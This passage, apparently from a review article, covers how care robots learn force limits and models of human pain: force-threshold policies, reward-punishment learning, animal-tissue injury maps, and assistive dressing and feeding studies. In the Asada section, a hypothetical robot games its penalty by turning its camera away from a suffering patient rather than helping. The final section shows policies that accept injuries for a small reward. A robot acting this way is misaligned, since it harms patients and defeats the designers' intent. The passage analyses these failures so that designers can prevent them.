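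FORGE's policy can still exceed its force threshold, however. In all three tasks, the average force was between 5.5 N and 8 N, but the average peak force was above 10 N, the highest threshold in training. The policy apparently learned to keep its typical force near the threshold and exceed it for short periods, which a nut can tolerate. An engineer who needed every peak on a forearm to stay below 35 N would have to choose a much lower threshold and then measure the peaks.

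### Raising the limit after a failure

Noseworthy and colleagues let the robot find a workable threshold by trial for a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N. The robot started at 7.5 N and added 5 N after every attempt it judged a failure, so the thresholds were 7.5 N, 12.5 N and 17.5 N. Only the last is high enough.

The robot has to detect whether an attempt has worked, which is hard to see when a loose part and a fastened one differ by a fraction of a millimetre. The policy therefore has an extra output that predicts success, and training penalises wrong predictions. This penalty could also encourage useful checks, such as pulling on a nut to test whether it has caught the thread.

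The buckle clicked into place in all ten trials of the procedure, nine times on the third attempt and once on the second. The threshold for the second attempt was 12.5 N, so the policy must have exceeded it in the trial that succeeded then. The policy correctly predicted whether it had succeeded in 27 of the 29 attempts. In the other two, it didn't detect that it had succeeded.

These trials always began from the same position, with no added error. When the researchers varied the initial position and set a high threshold from the start, the robot succeeded in only six of ten attempts because the buckle slipped in the gripper. They conclude that one threshold is sometimes too crude for a whole task, since the buckle needs a light touch until it is aligned and a hard push afterwards.

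The procedure finds how much force the task needs, not how much the part can take. With a buckle, the gap between the two is usually large enough to avoid damage. If the washing arm raised its threshold every time some dirt remained, it would eventually reach a force that removes the dirt, even if that force hurt the patient. The search would need an upper limit from another source, such as the human pain data.

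### CG-RL: a guaranteed stiffness and a learned force

Putting a force limit in the reward doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within it, but the controller applies a stiffness setting directly. The CG-RL system that He and Deng built relies on this difference. They tested it only in simulation, where a robot arm pushes a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees. The task was inspired by driving inclined screws into timber. The policy receives a force limit between 6.5 N and 9 N. It chooses the insertion speed, small corrections to a scripted path, and a controller gain $K$, which determines how stiffly the arm follows its target.

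Software then restricts the requested gain to a permitted range:

$K = \min\big(\max(K_{request},\ K_{min}),\ K_{max}\big)$

If the range is 1,500 to 1,600 and the policy outputs 1,650, the controller applies 1,600. Nothing the network has learned can move the applied command outside the range. The same method doesn't work for force, because force depends on friction, alignment and the material as well as on the robot's command.

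An insertion counted as a success only if the peg reached its full depth, the force stayed within the limit at every step of the simulation, and the gain stayed within its range. CG-RL succeeded in 85.8 percent of runs, averaged over five separately trained policies, compared with 50.1 percent for a controller with its gain fixed at the middle of the range. CG-RL inserted the peg in 96.5 percent of runs, so in roughly one run in nine it inserted the peg but exceeded the force limit.

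In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend distinguishing formal guarantees of safety from statistical and empirical evidence. Under that distinction, CG-RL has a formal guarantee for the gain but only evidence from simulation for the force.

The overall success rate doesn't show whether the policy uses the force limit. A version that never received the limit succeeded in 82.4 percent of runs. Another, which received the gain range instead, reached 89.3 percent by being cautious under every limit. The differences between these versions and CG-RL were not statistically significant.

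He and Deng therefore varied the limit in small steps and recorded the policy's commanded insertion speed. CG-RL commanded higher speeds as the limit rose, while the speed commanded by the version without the limit barely changed. At the strictest limit in the training range, 6.5 N, CG-RL succeeded in 36.9 percent of runs and the other version in 3.1 percent. These results are better evidence that the policy had learned to respond to the value of the limit.

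The policy's ability to adjust the gain seems less important. When He and Deng replaced its requests with a constant 1,550 and kept the permitted range, the drop in performance was small and not statistically significant.

CG-RL coped well with softer contact and sensor noise, but its success rate fell to 14.9 percent when friction exceeded the range it had trained on. Every method scored zero when all the changes in conditions occurred together. At a limit of 5.5 N, most of the pegs still went in, but every run exceeded the limit. The tests counted only force along the axis of the hole. A tilted hole also produces large sideways forces, which could damage a part without counting as a violation.

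### A reflex without a force sensor

FORGE and CG-RL both give the policy a reading of contact force. Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, trained a policy for the robot company Neuromeka that works without a force reading. When something blocks an arm, its joints lag behind the angles the controller commands, roughly in proportion to the load. The policy receives the last half second of joint positions and lags, and can use them to respond to contact.

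The policy acts as a reflex between the part of the system that decides where the hand should go and the controller that drives the joints. A planner, a human operator or another policy supplies the target, and the reflex alters it 50 times a second if the arm meets resistance.

In training, one of three virtual forces, or none, acts on the simulated hand, which never touches an ordinary object. A spring pulls the hand towards a point in space. A plane pushes back when the hand goes below it but lets it slide freely, as a tabletop does during wiping. A rail pulls the hand back towards a straight line, much as a hole guides a peg.

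The reward encourages the policy to follow its target only as far as the force threshold allows. Suppose the plane has a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre, the threshold is 10 N, and the command places the hand 45 mm below the surface. Reaching that point would take 45 N. The training program therefore rewards the policy for moving to a substitute target 10 mm below the surface, where the force is 10 N. It also applies an excess-force penalty borrowed from FORGE.

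Nguyen and colleagues compared the reflex with a conventional controller that converts the commanded hand position straight into joint angles. The three tasks provide different kinds of evidence about force:

| Task | Threshold | Force with the reflex | Source of the force data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a box | 2 N | At or below 2 N | Simulation only |
| Following a surface | 10 N | 95 percent of the time below about 7.5 N | Simulation only |
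| Inserting a peg | 10 N | Average of 4.8 to 7.6 N, peaks up to 40 N | Estimated from motor currents on a real arm |

A humanoid robot pressed its palms against a 1 kg box to lift it, with each hand commanded to one of five depths between 7.5 and 17.5 cm inside the box. With the reflex, the robot lifted the real box at all five depths. With the conventional controller, it lifted the box at the four shallowest depths, but its arms began to shake violently at the deepest. The robot had no force or torque sensors, so the researchers replayed the movements in simulation to obtain the forces.

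The box also had latches that rested on the robot's hands, and these probably carried most of the weight. Two palms pressing with 2 N each can hold up only about 4 N by friction, even with a friction coefficient of 1, and the box weighed nearly 10 N. The experiment shows that the reflex can override a badly wrong command, but not that the robot could lift an ordinary box with so light a squeeze.

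Following a surface is the closest of the three tasks to washing. In simulation, the arm slid over one flat surface and twelve rough ones whose height varied by ±20 mm, while its commands placed the hand up to 45 mm below the nominal surface. The reflex kept the force about as low as a controller that regulates force in one direction and position in the others. Unlike that controller, the reflex did not need the pressing direction and force to be set in advance, but it did need a simple rule for detecting when contact had begun. This test did not include real surfaces or skin.

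The peg task ran on real hardware, with a 12 mm peg and holes with clearances as small as 0.02 mm. A second learned policy searched for the hole and sent its commands through the reflex. With 0.1 mm of clearance, when the robot knew the position of the hole, the reflex succeeded in all 50 attempts and the conventional controller in 48. When the robot's estimate was 9 mm out, the reflex succeeded in 42 of 50 and the conventional controller in 26. With 0.02 mm of clearance, the reflex succeeded in 36 to 58 percent of attempts, depending on the position error, and the conventional controller in at most 22 percent.

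In the tighter holes, the reflex more than halved the average force. But the force still peaked at 40 N, four times the threshold, compared with 74 N for the conventional controller, and the researchers had already filtered out the shortest spikes. Nearly all the failures with either controller occurred after the peg had entered the hole and jammed. As with FORGE, the training greatly reduced force but did not impose a maximum.

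### Learning reward and punishment separately

All these systems combine penalties and gains into a single total, so the learning algorithm treats a movement that gains ten points and loses eight the same as one that gains two and loses none. In *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, Elfwing and Seymour note that the brain may have a separate system for punishment and ask whether robots would benefit from one too. Their algorithm, MaxPain, is the closest counterpart in reinforcement learning to learned pain.

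*Pain* (Seymour, 2019) describes the main function of pain as directing behaviour away from harm, both immediately and in the long run. A person who has burned a hand on a stove becomes careful before touching it again. MaxPain gives a robot something similar by learning to predict punishment as well as reward.

It splits each outcome into a reward $r^+$, which is zero or positive, and a punishment $r^-$, which is zero or negative. For each action $a$ in a situation $s$, it then learns two predictions, moving each towards a target:

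$Q^+(s,a) \rightarrow r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a')$

$Q^-(s,a) \rightarrow r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a')$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows, $a'$ is any action available there, and $\gamma$ is a number below one that discounts later outcomes. The reward prediction assumes that the robot will make the best choice next time, while the punishment prediction assumes that it will make the worst one.

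Suppose the washing arm can clean close to a drip needle or stay away from it. Near the needle, a careful next movement does no harm, while a careless one costs ten points. An ordinary learner assumes that it will choose the careful movement, so it sees no disadvantage in going there. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, MaxPain predicts a punishment of

$0 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -9$

for moving towards the needle, one step before any harm can occur. If that route promises eight points of reward and the safer route six, equal weights for reward and punishment give scores of −0.5 and 3. The arm keeps its distance.

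The idea of separate predictions is older than MaxPain. *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (2013) proposes one model for future reward and another for future punishment. It also mentions an earlier pole-balancing system that learned to predict several types of "pain", each representing a way to fail.

Assuming the worst can make a robot too timid, since almost any useful movement near a person could go wrong if the next movement were bad enough. Results have also been mixed. *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) compared MaxPain with its own two-part algorithm and found that MaxPain performed poorly at playing a game. Playing a game is very different from controlling a robot, and the paper was proposing a competing method, but the result suggests that separating reward from punishment doesn't automatically improve performance.

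*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) replaces the strict best and worst cases of earlier versions with smoother estimates and sorts past experiences into separate stores for learning about reward and punishment. Its tests used a small wheeled robot in a simulated maze.

The two predictions in these versions develop mostly independently. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, linked them, so that the part that avoids punishment influences the part that seeks reward:

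$\pi^+(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{avoid}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\eta\, Q^+(s,a)\big)$

The formula gives the probability of choosing each action, and $\eta$ sets how strongly predicted reward affects it. If the avoiding part gives a risky action a probability of 1 percent and a safe one 99 percent, and both have the same predicted reward, the robot's reward-seeking part also chooses the risky one only 1 percent of the time. With $\eta$ at 1, the risky action's predicted reward would have to be 4.6 points higher for the two to be equally likely. Early in training, when the reward predictions are unreliable, the algorithm gives them less influence so that a few bad predictions don't rule out useful actions.

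Wang and Uchibe report that their method led to safer behaviour and more stable learning than three other methods in grid puzzles and simulated robot navigation, with comparable task performance. They contrast it with constrained reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent failures, while theirs treats failures as useful experience. A simulated robot can hit as many walls as it needs to while learning, but it would be unacceptable for a robot to have to hurt patients to learn what hurts them.

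Another recent model, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats pain as a belief instead of a direct penalty. The agent uses a series of harmful and harmless signals to estimate the probability that it is in pain, then subtracts a multiple of that probability from its reward. One version imitates chronic pain by updating the belief slowly, so the agent's reward can stay reduced after the harmful signals stop. A robot with a persistent pain signal might protect a damaged joint, but it might also avoid a task long after the joint is repaired.

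None of these successors to MaxPain measured contact force in the tests described here. The tests mostly involved avoiding collisions while moving around, so the methods shouldn't be expected to work unchanged for peg insertion or washing.

### What the robots learned

Only some of the systems learned anything that resembles a pain threshold:

| System | What engineers supplied | What training or trials found | How to change the limit |
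|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE policy | A range of thresholds and the size of the penalty | How to move under a given threshold | Enter a new value |
| FORGE's threshold tuning | A starting value and a step size | A threshold at which the task succeeds | Repeat the trials |
| CG-RL | A force limit and a permitted gain range | How fast and how stiffly to insert under the limit | Enter a new value |
| Neuromeka reflex | One threshold for each trained policy | How to yield to contact | Retrain the policy |
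| MaxPain and its successors | Which outcomes count as punishment, and how bad they are | Which actions are likely to lead to punishment | Change the punishments and retrain |

FORGE, CG-RL and the Neuromeka reflex learned behaviour subject to a numerical limit. FORGE's tuning also found the limit, using a simple search rather than training a network. MaxPain learned to predict punishment, which can warn a robot about a situation before any force has built up.

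A policy that takes the threshold as an input is the easiest for an inspector of the washing arm to examine. The inspector can enter 20 N, then 35 N, and measure whether the force changes accordingly, as He and Deng did in simulation. The reflex and MaxPain have no such setting.

In every case, people decided beforehand what counted as harm. The simulator could calculate the excess force because an engineer had chosen the threshold, and MaxPain could predict the penalty for touching the needle only because someone had set it at ten points. Simulated contact with a peg provides no reports of pain, so a robot needs data from people to learn what hurts a patient.

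## Teaching a robot what hurts people

A robot can't learn what injures a patient by trial and error, as it can learn what breaks a connector, because nobody may injure patients to give it examples. Zhang and colleagues list the scarcity of recorded failures and near misses as one reason safety lags in robots that run on large general-purpose models.

The data therefore lack the contacts that matter most. Suppose the washing arm has recorded 10,000 strokes on volunteers, none above 20 N and none painful. A model trained on these records can learn that gentle strokes are harmless, but its prediction for 60 N is a guess. To fill this gap, researchers use dead animal tissue, simulated people, volunteers' reports of mild discomfort and written accounts of past accidents, all of which leave out part of what a patient would feel.

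### Injury maps from animal tissue

Sami Haddadin and colleagues (2012), in *On making robots understand safety*, used drop tests on pig tissue to link a robot's mass, speed and contact shape to the resulting injury. For a given shape, their results show which combinations of mass and speed leave the tissue intact and which bruise, cut or break it.

A controller can use the map in reverse to set the arm's speed. It calculates the effective mass of the part that might hit someone, then uses that mass and the shape of the surface to find the highest speed at which the tests did not produce the injury in question. It slows the arm to that speed. The programmer doesn't have to assume a stiffness for the tissue, as the two-mass formula requires, because the tests were done on tissue.

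Kirschner and colleagues built a map of this kind for the hand from their drop tests on pig claws and chicken drumsticks. They then checked the map with a robot arm that drove a screwdriver, and later the edge of a thin electronics board, into pig claws tied in front of a wooden wall. At 0.1 m/s, the screwdriver hit the bone in 16 of 19 attempts and left eight imprints in the skin. At 0.2 m/s, the board hit the bone and left an imprint in all 13 attempts. Neither tool opened the skin or damaged muscle or bone.

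The map works for pig claws, but it is much less certain how well it would work for a human hand, because the two kinds of animal tissue gave very different results. The table shows the average peak force in the impacts that cut the skin.

| Shape | Pig claw | Chicken drumstick |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 1,279 N | 93 N |
| Pointed corner | 496 N | 78 N |
| Thin sheet | 860 N | 94 N |

Pig skin withstood 6 to 14 times as much force as chicken skin. If human skin lies between the two, the wedge would cut it at between 93 N and 1,279 N, and a cautious engineer would have to work from the lower figure. The pig results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 772 N for the wedge, and the team repeated each combination of settings only three times.

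The comparison for bone was more reassuring. The thin sheet damaged pig bone at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 N. In an earlier study, researchers clamped fingers from human cadavers in car windows, and most of the fractures began between 1,011 and 2,129 N, with outliers as low as 291 N.

Later work by the same group expresses the limits as energy, which a controller can cap directly. A robot part with effective mass $m$ and speed $v$ carries the kinetic energy $K = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so an energy limit gives a speed limit:

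$v = \sqrt{\dfrac{2K}{m}}$

In the tests for the *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, one pendulum carried the pig tissue and recoiled as a struck arm would, while a second swung into it at an angle of 45 or 70 degrees. A pointed corner did not open the skin at energies below 0.78 joules. At that limit, a part with an effective mass of 1.5 kg could move at up to 1.02 m/s, and one of 12 kg at up to 0.36 m/s. Head-on impacts opened the skin at less than half the energy of these angled impacts, so the permitted speeds for a direct hit would be at least 29 percent lower.

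The 0.78-joule limit is imprecise. The lightest pendulum with that corner weighed 1.43 kg and its slowest speed was 1 m/s, so the lowest energy tested was about 0.72 joules. The limit is therefore almost at the bottom of the tested range, and even the gentlest setting cut some samples. The researchers ask for further tests at lower energy. They also expect human skin to be no tougher than pig skin, so the true limit for a person may be lower still.

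A more basic problem is that dead tissue, such as a pig's claw from the slaughterhouse, can't feel pain. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the permitted strain on a worker depends on either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise. Kirschner and colleagues warn that examiners can't reliably recognise bruises in dead tissue either. They suggest comparing it with living specimens, such as rabbits' legs, but want tests on dead tissue done first to keep the number of such experiments low. A drop-test map could stop the washing arm from moving fast enough for its metal clip to cut someone, but it doesn't help in deciding how hard the arm should press the cloth.

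### Simulated patients

A robot can make any number of bad contacts with a simulated patient without hurting anyone. The simulator calculates the force of each contact, and the designers penalise forces they consider harmful. But they still have to choose the penalty, as they did with the excess-force penalties for pegs and nuts.

The simulated forces may also be wrong. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) used simulation to train a policy for a robot arm that helps people dress by pulling a sleeve over the hand and up to the shoulder. The policy often snagged the garment on real people. Simulated garments tend to be stretchier and more slippery than real ones, so the sleeve rarely caught in the simulator, and training included almost no examples of the event most likely to hurt someone. The team set a force threshold of 40 in the simulator, in units that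 don't correspond to newtons.

Movement also makes training difficult. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot that could dress people who scratch an itch or lower a tired arm partway through. Their simulator could not stably model cloth on a moving arm, so they trained the robot on simulated people who kept still.

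Simulated bodies can be crude in other ways. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) describes a planner that searches for a comfortable and efficient path for bringing a bite of food into the mouth. The planner models the mouth as a rigid oval tube and the food as a rigid object. Six users without disabilities significantly preferred the planned paths to a fixed feeding position, so even a crude model can improve comfort. But real lips and cheeks give way, so a planner that uses a rigid tube can detect whether the fork touches the mouth but not whether the touch hurts.

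### What volunteers can report

Volunteers can report pain from contact that is too mild to injure them. A robot can learn from their words, button presses, facial expressions or choices between two kinds of contact.

People take time to report pain, whether they speak or press a button. Suppose someone presses a button 0.4 seconds after a contact begins to hurt. If the force is rising by 20 N per second, the reading at the press is 8 N above the force at which the pain began. A policy that chooses 15 movements a second will have made six more by then, so a learning algorithm that attributes the pain to the latest movement picks the wrong one. Engineers can raise the force more slowly, or attribute the pain to all the movements of the last second, which makes the training signal less precise.

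Speech at least carries more detail than a button press. From a complaint about a sore stomach, the designers of a system like PrioriTouch can learn which body part needs a lower threshold. Silence is harder to use because a patient who doesn't complain may be comfortable, asleep or used to being handled roughly. A robot that counts every stroke without a complaint as harmless will learn to press too hard on the people who complain least.

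Politeness distorts the answers too, especially when the researcher who built the robot is standing beside the bed. If every volunteer adds one point to a comfort rating out of kindness, the extra point cancels when researchers compare two controllers, so they may still be able to tell which is more comfortable, but not whether either one is comfortable. Pressing a button that stops the robot also ends the wash, so someone who badly wants to be clean may put up with some pain rather than press it.

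Facial expression avoids part of this problem, since people often grimace before deciding whether to complain. But cold water can also cause a grimace, and some people's faces show little expression. Parkinson's disease, for example, can stiffen the face.

Nurses already have to judge pain in patients who can't describe it. For people with advanced dementia, many use the PAINAD scale, which Warden, Hurley and Volicer published in 2003. The nurse scores five things from zero to two: breathing, sounds such as moaning, facial expression, body language, and how hard it is to console the person. A robot could monitor some of the same signs. They would suggest that the patient was distressed, but they wouldn't show whether the cloth, a stiff hip or a strange machine in the room had caused it. For patients who feel little or no pain, the robot still needs a limit based on injury data.

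The fourth kind of report is a choice. The robot strokes the forearm twice, once more gently and once more firmly, and the person says which they preferred. A common method of learning from such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each stroke a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of preferring stroke A to stroke B is

$P(A \text{ over } B) = \dfrac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$

If a 10 N stroke has a score of 2 and a 20 N stroke has a score of 1, the model predicts that people will choose the gentler one 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices.

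Most people find it easier to compare two strokes than to rate one. But scores learned from these comparisons have an order and no zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probability of each preference unchanged. Someone who receives two painful strokes will still prefer one of them, so comparisons alone can teach a robot to be gentler but can't show it where pain begins. To learn that, the robot needs at least some of the volunteers to say when a stroke hurt.

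Massage makes the choices harder to interpret, because a client may prefer the firmer stroke for its effect on a stiff muscle even though it hurts more. The score then combines benefit and pain into one number, like the reward totals in the previous section.

### Dressing with a learned force predictor

Sun and colleagues had a dressing robot learn to predict force instead of pain. A policy trained in simulation uses depth-camera images of the arm and the garment to propose movements. A second network, trained only on real people, uses the same images, the last five force readings and a proposed movement to predict the force the person will feel next.

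At every step, the system samples a set of possible movements and discards those with a predicted force above 5.4 N. It then carries out the remaining movement that the camera-based policy ranks highest. If none remain, it takes the movement with the lowest predicted force. That happened in about 4 percent of steps.

To train the predictor, the team collected a modest amount of data, dressing 11 volunteers in 264 trials. Some of the movements were random, so the predictor could learn from mistakes that a good policy wouldn't make. In a test where a second simulator stood in for the real world, the predictor needed 225 practice dressings, while a constrained policy with a self-adjusting multiplier needed more than 8,000 and covered less of the arm with the sleeve. This difference matters because an ethics board probably wouldn't approve thousands of practice dressings on patients.

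The main experiment had ten new volunteers aged 19 to 36. Each went through 24 trials with a hospital gown and a cardigan, holding the arm still in two different poses. A trial stopped if the person asked or if the force exceeded 15 N. With the predictor, the robot backed off before the sleeve snagged, so the sleeve covered 81 percent of the arm on average, compared with 71 percent for each of two versions without it. The average excess over 5.4 N was 0.089 N with the predictor, and 0.34 N and 0.39 N for the other two.

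An average excess of 0.089 N is small, but it is taken over the whole trial. A robot that pulled with 14.3 N for one percent of the trial and stayed below the threshold for the rest would have the same score. In a 50-second trial, that is half a second of pulling just below the force at which the trial would have stopped.

The team chose the 5.4 N threshold from the forces in earlier dressings that had gone well and thought it would be comfortable. Nobody measured the force at which a tight sleeve begins to hurt. The robot learned which movements produce force, and the researchers supplied the link between force and comfort. The volunteers checked that link afterwards by rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the force was appropriate and whether the process was comfortable. The median answer to both was 6, significantly higher than for the other two versions. As with other ratings of this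 kind, the difference between versions is more reliable than the scores themselves.

The predictor's average error was 0.006 N for the people it had trained on and 0.048 N for new people. Even the larger error is tiny compared with 5.4 N, but both groups were mostly young, kept their arms still and wore short-sleeved T-shirts. Sun and colleagues expect that a predictor trained on older people would work for them, but had not tested this.

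Hao and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier system, let the volunteers move. They argue that a system that mainly filters out forceful movements may avoid force at the expense of getting the sleeve on. Their policy instead takes both the force reading and the camera image as input. Both matter because a small change in elbow angle can snag a sleeve, and the camera can't see the elbow once cloth covers it.

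The team first recorded 192 dressings of eight people aged 21 to 29, then used the recordings to adjust a policy trained in simulation. This required scoring how well each dressing was going, so they had a model that understands images and text compare pairs of pictures and choose the one in which the jacket was further on. They combined 4,000 of these choices with 4,000 based on the assumption that later pictures show more progress, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all of them. In the final study, with 12 people and 264 trials, the sleeve covered an average of 85 percent of the arm despite the movement.

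The image model assessed only progress. For safety, the team subtracted a separate penalty when the robot measured excessive force. Using force readings makes sense because a picture of a sleeve halfway up an arm looks much the same whether the cloth is loose or painfully tight.

A newer system, *Dressing in Motion* (2026), learns from demonstrations on people who keep still and tracks the person's arm movements during dressing. Its developers consider earlier work limited in its real-time adaptation. All of these systems dress one arm and start with the garment already in the gripper.

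### Feeding and bathing

Feeding someone who can't lean forward means putting a fork inside the mouth, where even a light push in the wrong place is unpleasant. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) describes a robot that finds the mouth with a camera and then reacts to the force on the fork. An extra wrist-like joint lets it turn the fork without swinging the whole arm near the person's face. Eleven participants compared it with several other robot methods and with a human feeder. They rated it the most comfortable and the safest of the robots that reached into the mouth.

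Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024), in *Feel the Bite*, went further in interpreting the force. A fork in the mouth may brush a tooth, or the person may have a muscle spasm, push the fork to a better place with their tongue, or bite down to take the food. The system learned to tell these contacts apart by how the signals change over time, and it reacts differently to each. It fed 13 people with a range of mobility limitations, who described it as comfortable and safe.

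This is a different kind of sensitivity from the dressing robot's. A spasm and a bite may press on the fork equally hard, yet a robot should probably give way to the first and hold steady for the second. A classifier trained on examples of both can tell them apart, which no force threshold can do. Collecting the examples also raises few ethical problems, because people can bite a fork or push it with the tongue without being hurt. The final test included people who need help eating, which neither the dressing study by Sun and colleagues nor the six-person feeding study did.

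Work on bathing has drawn on other sources. The 2026 care benchmark described in the first section uses simulated tissue and published pain data, PrioriTouch uses what people say they can tolerate, and Lakshmipathy and Pollard use recordings of humans washing someone. Recorded demonstrations contain a carer's skill, such as easing off over a bony wrist, but hardly any harm. A robot that imitates them can learn what good washing feels like at the hand, but it will have seen no examples of what happens when the pressure is doubled.

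### Judging danger from pictures and text

Hospitals have a lot of data on how people get hurt, and researchers can use it without injuring anyone. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used hospital injury reports to build part of ASIMOV, a set of tests for vision-language models. These models take images and text as input and respond in text, and some robots use them to decide what to do next. The tests check whether a model recognises that an action or situation is undesirable, for instance because it could injure someone.

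The best result in the 2025 paper was 84.3 percent agreement with human judgements, or about one disagreement in six. The model reached it with the help of a "constitution", a list of rules for robots that the researchers had generated automatically. Models have improved a lot since then, so newer ones probably do better on the same questions.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduces a successor, ASIMOV-2.0. ASIMOV-2.0 adds generated images and videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous, and tests whether a model detects the risk and intervenes. It also covers the robot's physical limits, such as a load too heavy for it.

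A high score on such tests is evidence of what Kim and colleagues call semantic safety, which concerns dangerous instructions, misunderstood goals and overlooked conditions. They list physical safety separately and point out that improving one layer of a robot doesn't make the whole system safe. In the washing arm, for example, a good vision-language model would probably recognise that nobody should scrub over a drip needle. It would have much more trouble with the force of a stroke, for three reasons.

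Force is nearly invisible. If the forearm has a stiffness of 5 N per millimetre, the cloth sinks only 4 mm deeper at 35 N than at 15 N, and it hides the dent. The injury reports don't supply this information, because a report may record that someone cut a hand on a metal edge but not how hard the hand pressed.

A model may also respond too slowly. In the slow approach to the forearm calculated earlier, the force rises by 0.25 N per millisecond, so it could rise by 250 N if a model took one second to respond.

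A model that has the right rule still has to turn it into numbers and places. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to exceed 5 N on a cable. A robot can obey it only if some part of the system identifies the cable, sets the limit at 5 N and enforces it during contact. They report that current models still make mistakes in linking words to forces, regions and tolerances in complicated physical situations.

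Such a model is therefore best used before contact starts. It could detect a plaster, a bruise or a needle and set a lower limit for that patch of skin, and a faster controller could then regulate the force. If the model missed the needle, the ordinary limit would still apply.

### Learning from the robot's own pain

Minoru Asada, a roboticist in Japan, has proposed a way for robots to care about human pain without a large store of human data. In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019), he puts forward the working hypothesis that a nervous system for pain is a key part of a robot's mind, and that empathy and morality could develop from it. Much of the paper is about consciousness. The part that bears on physical contact can do without it, because a robot pain signal is enough to state the argument:

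1. A robot with a pain signal learns from its own accidents which events set the signal off.
2. The robot learns to recognise other bodies as similar to its own. Asada's model for this is the mirror neuron system, brain cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same.
3. When the robot sees such an event happen to a person, it produces a version of its own pain signal.
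4. Because the robot acts to reduce its pain signal, it will act to spare the person.

The first premise raises no problems, since several of the skins and learning methods described earlier do something like what it describes. The second and third depend on how well damage to a robot predicts damage to a person, which is a serious problem for the proposal.

The loads that damage a robot differ from those that hurt a person, as in the first section's example of the washing arm. A single conversion factor can't correct for this, because the contacts that are worse for a robot aren't always worse for a person. Bathwater at 60 °C scalds a person but doesn't harm a steel gripper, while a splash of cool water on exposed electronics can ruin a robot but doesn't hurt skin. Lying with one heel in the same position overnight can give a person a pressure sore, but a robot can rest on the same spot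 for a year without damage.

Designers could give the robot a body that fails under the same conditions as ours, with soft skin that signals pain at the pressures and temperatures that hurt people. But they would need human pain data to calibrate the skin, as the Hong Kong team reportedly did. The robot would then learn from its own accidents only what the designers had already built into the skin.

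Suppose that the prediction were perfect anyway. The fourth premise would still not follow from the other three, because knowing that an action will hurt someone is different from having a reason to avoid it. A torturer may predict pain very well. In a robot, a prediction changes behaviour only through the quantity that the robot maximises. Take an arm that scores each action as

$\text{task reward} - w \times \text{predicted pain of the person}$

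If $w$ is zero, the arm can predict pain perfectly and still keep scrubbing. An engineer has to set $w$ above zero, and the prediction doesn't determine what the value should be.

The most attractive feature of Asada's proposal is that the robot predicts a person's pain and also produces its own pain signal in response, much as a person winces at someone else's injury. The robot already acts to reduce that signal, so no extra term is necessary.

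It also creates a loophole. Suppose the robot loses ten points for seeing a patient in pain, three for interrupting the wash to relieve the patient, and one for turning the camera away. It loses the fewest points by turning the camera away. People do this too, when they leave the room because they can't bear to watch. To close the loophole, designers would have to tie the penalty to the patient's actual condition, whether or not the robot is looking. They would then be using the formula above again, with an estimate of human pain and a weight they chose, and the robot's own pain signal would no longer motivate it.

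A robot that has learned from its own skin that small, hard objects do more damage than broad, soft ones may need fewer human pain reports to learn the same about people. Researchers could test this by training two robots, only one of which has a history of damage to its own skin, on the same small set of volunteers' pain reports and comparing how well they predict the reports of new volunteers.

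## How learned sensitivity fails

A robot can learn from good data about pain and still hurt people. It may learn during training that an occasional injury is worth the reward, or forget a danger it has long avoided. It may also encounter skin, tools or sensors unlike those in its data.

### Trading harm for reward

Suppose the washing arm can choose between a slow stroke and a fast one. The fast stroke earns 0.1 points more because it saves time, but once in 2,000 strokes it tears the patient's skin, which costs 100 points. The expected cost of a fast stroke is

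$\dfrac{1}{2{,}000} \times 100 = 0.05$

Reinforcement learning maximises the average total reward, so the policy uses the fast stroke every time and gains 0.05 points on each. Over 10,000 strokes, that means about five injuries, even though the training has worked correctly given the numbers the designers chose.

If the penalty is above 200 points, the fast stroke loses more points on average than it gains. But with a penalty of 1,000 points, the policy would still take any shortcut worth 0.1 points if its risk were below 1 in 10,000. With a penalty of a million points, even a slow stroke with a one-in-a-million risk carries an average penalty of one point. If that stroke earns less than a point, the arm scores best by never touching the patient.

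Under an average-cost constraint, raising the reward for a harmful action doesn't raise the amount of harm allowed. Suppose the designers allow an average of one injury per 10,000 strokes, slow strokes are harmless, and fast strokes cause one injury per 2,000. The policy then uses the fast stroke one time in five, which reaches the limit, and would do the same if the fast stroke earned ten times as much reward.

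A worst-case constraint forbids any stroke that could cause an injury under the conditions the designers consider possible. That rules out the fast stroke, however high its reward. The constraint may also rule out slow strokes if those conditions include a patient who jerks at the worst moment. A loose metal clip can still cut someone if the designers didn't consider it.

| Rule in training | Strokes chosen | Expected injuries in 10,000 strokes |
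|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 points | All fast | 5 |
| Penalty of 1,000 points | All slow | 0 |
| At most one injury per 10,000 strokes on average | One in five fast | 1 |
| No stroke that could injure | All slow | 0 |

Both zeros depend on slow strokes being harmless and on the policy having learned the true risk of fast ones. That risk is difficult to learn because a batch of 1,000 fast strokes has a 61 percent chance of containing no injury, and a policy trained on an injury-free batch learns that fast strokes carry no risk.

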